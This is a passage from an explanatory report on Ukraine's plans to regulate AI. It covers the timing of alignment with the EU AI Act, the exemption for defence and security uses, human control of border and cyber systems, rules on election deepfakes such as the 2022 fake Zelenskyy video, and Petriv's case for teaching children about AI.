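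The announcement was also less of a change than it seemed. A government plan approved in May 2025 had already required the ministry to submit a bill to the Cabinet in the fourth quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *AI regulation* (2025), an October announcement of joint work with the EU, set 2027 as the end of the self-regulation stage and 2030 as the date for bringing EU standards into legislation. These dates are compatible if the ministry drafts the bill in 2026 and parliament takes several years to pass it or phase it in. By early December 2026, no draft appeared to be public. Petriv does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill.

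Meanwhile, Ekonomichna Pravda, a Ukrainian business news site, reported that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital rules, would postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. That date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools. Duties for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts, start on 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Petriv and Spesyvtseva correctly gave August 2026 as the deadline for member states to open a sandbox, but the amendment moved that deadline, which does not bind Ukraine, to August 2027.

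A Ukrainian law that copied the original dates would have needed amending within months. The postponement does not undermine the two lawyers' main argument, because the Act will still apply on accession. But accession may be further off than Ukraine had hoped. In October 2026, LB.ua reported that Germany's ambassador was pleased that Kyiv had stopped talking about joining in 2027 or 2028.

### Acting early or waiting

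Stanislav Yukhymenko, of the Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting in Kyiv, supports alignment but opposes rushing it. In a column summarised in European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026), he argues that adopting the Act is inevitable, that it could build international trust in Ukrainian technology and attract investment, and that ignoring European standards would close off one of the world's largest markets. But he warns that a premature and overly strict law could stifle a growing industry, and he sees the EU's delays as a chance to prepare carefully.

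Yukhymenko also estimates that compliance would be mainly a matter of "discipline and time" for most companies, but that total costs could reach tens of millions of euros over three to five years if 10 to 15 per cent of Ukraine's AI companies developed high-risk systems. Ukraine has about 240 AI companies, so that share would be 24 to 36 firms. If they bore all of the cost, even a total of €20 million would come to more than €500,000 each. The share is an assumption, and a Ukrainian law would add less than this figure because exporters would have to pay much of the cost under EU law anyway.

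In June 2025, when he was still minister, Mykhailo Fedorov argued for waiting. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025), he said that Ukraine lacked the kind of developed AI market that needs strict regulation. He promised not to adopt European acts "word for word" and to take account of competition and freedom, though he accepted that businesses needed some legal framework. His deputy Oleksandr Bornyakov had earlier warned, in a statement published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation, that drastic moves could slow the industry. A small market is a reason to keep the early duties light, but Ukraine would lose most of its freedom to depart from the European text when it joined the EU.

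Parliament's Research Service says internal AI policies cannot fully replace legislation because they bind only the organisations that adopt them. This is the clearest reason not to rely on voluntary rules for long. The recruitment company's competitor, for example, could refuse to sign the Code and reject applicants without explanation.

Ukraine could make this choice separately for each part of the law. It could start reforming data protection and training a regulator now, since it will need both and they take years, and time companies' duties to follow the EU's new dates. This would fit Petriv and Spesyvtseva's call for early alignment while avoiding most of the costs that worry Yukhymenko and Fedorov. It would also address the ministry's original objection that Ukraine had nobody to enforce an AI law, provided the state could find the money during the war.

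Oleksii Kostenko, who heads a research laboratory at Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences, objects to the European model itself in *Щит має бути дешевшим за меч* (2026), an article for the news site ZN.UA. According to the business news site Status's summary, he argues that the EU wrote its Act for peaceful uses of AI, while Ukraine already uses the technology to guide drones and stop Russian attacks. He wants a Ukrainian law that reflects this experience, favours technologies that make defence cheaper than attack, sets clear limits on how the authorities use AI, and guarantees citizens' rights. The EU Act leaves military AI to national governments, so Ukraine could copy it and still add rules for defence, but would have to write those rules itself.

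## AI in wartime: security uses, deepfakes and children's education

The EU AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies or operates it. Petriv and Spesyvtseva explain that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Ukraine plans a similar exemption. In the White Paper, the Ministry of Digital Transformation promises not to propose regulating AI in the defence sector. It reasons that Russia would not restrict its own military AI, so restricting Ukraine's by law would only put Ukraine at a disadvantage. The ministry thinks responsible use of military AI is achievable only through international humanitarian law, with a new or updated convention and a way to check that states comply.

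This reasoning is persuasive for weapons but less so for systems that Ukrainian officials use on people in Ukraine, because Russia gains little if an officer must check a facial recognition match before detaining someone. The ministry's solution, an international convention, would restrain the Russian army only if Russia joined and complied, and the ministry gives no reason to expect either.

Officials have also used the war as an argument against strict rules for civilian AI. In a May 2025 speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynotes* (2025), deputy minister Oleksandr Bornyakov said Ukraine could not let regulation stifle innovation while technology was the backbone of its economy and defence. At the same event, Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, called it a myth that regulation holds back innovation. He blamed Europe's lag on problems such as underdeveloped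 capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws, and argued that safer technology would win trust and eventually customers. He was speaking about Europe in general, so his argument may not apply to a country at war.

### When the police take over a military system

Petriv and Spesyvtseva point out that a military AI system falls under the EU AI Act once someone also uses it for civilian, humanitarian, policing or public safety purposes. Whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies.

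Suppose an army uses facial recognition to identify enemy soldiers in drone footage, and the police then use the same software to search recorded street video for a robbery suspect. The Act doesn't cover the army's use, but in an EU country the police use would be high-risk. The police would need permission from a court or a similar authority no later than 48 hours after starting the search. Two trained people would normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acted on it, although national law can waive this for the police. The software would also need the same documentation as other high-risk systems, and the army might want to keep that documentation secret.

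Ukraine is likely to face this problem often. In its draft *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, the ministry calls defence the country's most mature use of AI, with systems already working in drones, geospatial intelligence, cyber defence and logistics. The ministry wants to turn defence technology into large civilian projects. The supply of military AI may also grow. According to the law firm Asters, the government approved an experimental project in March 2026 that gives developers access to software made by the defence ministry and military units so they can build new military AI.

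Kozhukhar and Petrenko describe Ukraine's defence exemption as aligned with the EU's. The two exemptions have the same aim, but the White Paper's passage on defence does not define the sector or explain what happens when a system moves to use outside it. Until Ukraine passes an AI law, a police force that adopts military software has only general laws to follow.

### Human control of security systems

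Petriv and Spesyvtseva want Ukraine to guarantee human control when it uses AI for national security. They specifically mention automated threat detection, identity checks at the border and cyber risk analysis. The law would require a human to make the final decision and would prohibit full autonomy in "critical scenarios". Agencies would test systems in simulations and keep logs of the AI's decisions. Outside experts would help assess the risks of new systems.

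When discussing risk assessment, they mention the interior ministry, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) and the State Border Guard Service. They do not propose rules for battlefield weapons or call for a ban on autonomous drones.

Under these rules, a border service might test a system that compares travellers' faces with their passport photos before installing it, using poor lighting, old photos and forged documents. If the system later reported a mismatch, an officer would examine the passport and decide whether to let the traveller through. The log would record both the system's result and the officer's decision. If officers almost never disagreed with the results, the service could check whether they were judging each case themselves or just accepting what the system reported. The EU Act does not class simple passport matching as high-risk, so the two lawyers' proposal is stricter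 than EU law on this point.

Cyber defence is a harder case because an attack can spread in seconds, and a system that waited for approval before blocking each suspicious connection might act too late. Petriv and Spesyvtseva do not define a critical scenario, so it is unclear whether they would allow automatic blocking that a person could later reverse. The ministry's later guidance, from April 2026, could help with a definition. According to the international law firm Morrison Foerster, it tells organisations to judge AI systems by their autonomy, from tools that help to draft text to agents that act across several systems. A law could set stricter controls for each higher level of autonomy.

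The two lawyers' proposal is also stricter than the American practice they describe. They write that the US Department of Defense formally keeps a human in the loop, but only where this does not conflict with operational needs. However, the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean having a human in the loop to approve each action. Petriv and Spesyvtseva also criticise the secrecy of American military AI programmes, because the lack of independent audits undermines trust in decisions that could affect human rights.

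The two lawyers' proposal for guaranteed human control conflicts with a broad defence exemption. The SBU investigates crimes but also strikes Russian targets, and border guards both check passports and fight at the front. If Ukraine exempted whole agencies, the human-control rule would not apply to the tasks the lawyers name. The EU's exemption depends on a system's purpose, so ordinary policing and border checks would still be covered by the law. But the exemption also includes national security, and a government could classify threat detection and much of cyber defence as national security.

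Petriv and Spesyvtseva recommend both harmonisation with the EU Act and human control in national security, but do not explain how to combine them. Ukraine could exempt combat systems from its general AI law and put the human-control rule in the laws that govern its security agencies, which EU law would allow. The two lawyers also propose a national pool of computing power for scientists and security institutions, with grants for teams working on defence, threat detection and disinformation. Before changing these laws, the state could take the simple first step of making testing and logs a condition of the grants, although the lawyers do not suggest this.

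### Election deepfakes and the 2022 surrender video

Petriv and Spesyvtseva propose amending the Electoral Code to make campaigns disclose their use of AI and deepfakes, and cite Texas and Virginia as states that have limited the use of AI to manipulate public opinion. But the laws from these states that they describe elsewhere in the paper deal with child abuse images, fraud and sexual images. Texas does have an election deepfake law, passed in 2019, which makes it a crime to publish certain deceptive videos shortly before a vote instead of requiring disclosure. Petriv and Spesyvtseva also do not say who would check campaign material or what the penalty would be.

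Such a duty could work against a Ukrainian party, which officials can identify and fine, but a foreign attacker is a different problem. *States and disinformation* (Taran, 2026) describes how hackers broke into the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 on 16 March 2022 and posted a fake video of President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. They also put the false message in the channel's live news ticker. The video spread on Telegram, VKontakte and Twitter, and had hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook before the company removed it. Zelenskyy quickly responded with a real video from a street in Kyiv.

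A disclosure law would not have stopped the hackers, who were already breaking the law and wanted viewers to believe the video was real. The EU's transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026, have the same limit. They require companies to build machine-readable marks into AI-generated content, and require people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose it. Nguyen (2026), in *Old Propaganda, New Technology*, warns that people can remove the marks or use tools that never add them. A missing mark therefore does not show that a video is genuine. Nguyen recommends treating marks as a reason to check further, not as proof.

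Labels might even help an attacker. Research that Nguyen reviews found that warnings on some false stories can make people more likely to believe stories without a warning. If Ukrainian voters got used to seeing labels on campaign deepfakes, an unlabelled Russian fake might look more credible. The research was on warnings about false information, not AI labels, so this is only a possible risk. It also found that warnings reduce belief in the stories that carry them, on average.

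The quick denial probably did more in 2022 than any label could have, and the video was also crude. A fake from November 2023, in which Ukraine's commander-in-chief Valerii Zaluzhnyi seemed to announce a coup, was much more convincing. Deepfakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. Nguyen cites a case at the European Court of Human Rights in which Russia claimed that a photo of one of its soldiers in Ukraine showed signs of fakery. Disclosure by political campaigns would not help a court assess that claim.

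Rules for platforms are better suited to foreign attacks, because platforms can remove or label a video even if nobody can find its maker. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as deliberate manipulation of their services, but only within the EU. Petriv's concern about the lack of oversight of foreign platforms, which the Council of Europe reported in 2025, is more relevant to the 2022 attack than her proposal for the Electoral Code.

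A disclosure duty would also miss false stories made without AI, which were still the majority in one count. In the war's first year, NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, debunked one deepfake about the war. In the third year it debunked 16, which were 11 per cent of the false claims it examined. The threat has grown since then. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation, quoted by Taran, counted 191 Russian operations using AI-generated content between the start of 2025 and spring 2026, with at least 84.5 million views.

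The amendment would still be useful for domestic campaigns. Parliament could strengthen it by extending it to campaigns that share other people's deepfakes, so that a party that reposted a Russian fake could not excuse itself by saying someone else had made it.

### Petriv's case for teaching children

According to the Council of Europe, Petriv sees education as the most effective defence against manipulation by algorithms. She argued this at the Internet Governance Forum on 25 June 2025, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #16 AI and Disinformation Countering the Threats to Democratic Dialogue* (2025). She said that children use AI a lot and can both spread disinformation and become its victims. She cited Matryoshka, a Russian campaign that used a Ukrainian refugee girl's face in a deepfake about disliking American schools. Petriv said the aim was to create distrust of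 Ukrainian refugees. She also warned that disinformation was becoming a form of bullying in schools, and that propagandists target future voters as well as present ones.

Petriv opposes banning children from using AI. She wants them to learn how it works and to question what they see, preferably with an AI companion instead of lectures. David Caswell, a journalism researcher on the panel, called the idea of a chatbot that teaches AI literacy "absolutely brilliant".

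The Matryoshka case also shows a limit of her argument. Lessons could not have prevented the campaign from using the girl's face. They might have helped the people who saw the video, but it was aimed mostly at people abroad, whom Ukrainian schools don't teach. The girl herself needed a platform that would remove the video quickly.

Petriv referred to UNESCO's programmes in Ukraine and its 2023 work on AI skills, but gave no test results showing that such lessons help children recognise fakes. At the same session, Jun Baek, from a youth group that teaches privacy and cybersecurity, said the scale of the problem made it very hard to solve through education. Maria Nordström, a Swedish government official, asked what happens to democracy when people question all information. A good test of Petriv's claim would therefore measure whether pupils both reject false stories and still believe true ones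 after the lessons.

Mikko Salo, who works on digital literacy in Finland, asked at what age children should learn about AI, since they must first be able to think for themselves. Petriv replied, without naming an age, that people already use AI with very young children and that it can help the children ask more questions. Lebid (2026) gives some support to Salo's caution in *Lesya Lytvynenko*, an interview with the founder of a Ukrainian education platform, noting that young children learn fast but lack the experience to judge information.

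Petriv is right that Ukraine cannot wait long. According to the ministry's draft strategy, 70 per cent of children aged 10 to 17 have already used AI, compared with 42 per cent of adults. The state's education portal has 25 sets of learning materials on AI, and its school app Mriia had more than 500,000 users by early 2026. But schools need new programmes and teacher training, according to the strategy, and low teacher pay is among the obstacles to reform. Salo's organisation faced a similar problem in Finland, where he said teachers were lost without AI guidelines. It pressed the government to write them and then produced a practical guide.

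CEDEM says Petriv has lectured on the subject for UNESCO to high school students and teachers. The lectures do not appear to be published, so it is unclear what she says about using generative AI at school.

She also has a commercial interest in the field. Tkach (2025), in *From «why?» to wisdom*, reports that Petriv is chief executive of Mahaon, which sells subscriptions to a service that answers questions from children aged 3 to 12 with AI-generated videos of up to 40 seconds. In May 2025 Mahaon had more than 700 active users, about 8 per cent of whom paid, and was trying to raise $350,000. It hoped to sell to schools as well as parents. This interest is a reason to want independent evidence for her argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

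The service Tkach describes is also quite different from the critical-thinking companion Petriv presented at the Forum. A child who asks why the sky is blue gets a short cartoon and can ask a follow-up question. Mahaon's co-founder Vitalii Mazhara says this encourages curiosity, but he does not describe any exercises in checking sources or spotting fakes. An AI teacher also has to be reliable, and NewsGuard told the Forum that leading chatbots repeated false claims in about 26 per cent of its tests at the time. Those tests used false news stories, which are harder than questions about the sky but closer to what a child would need help with during a disinformation campaign.
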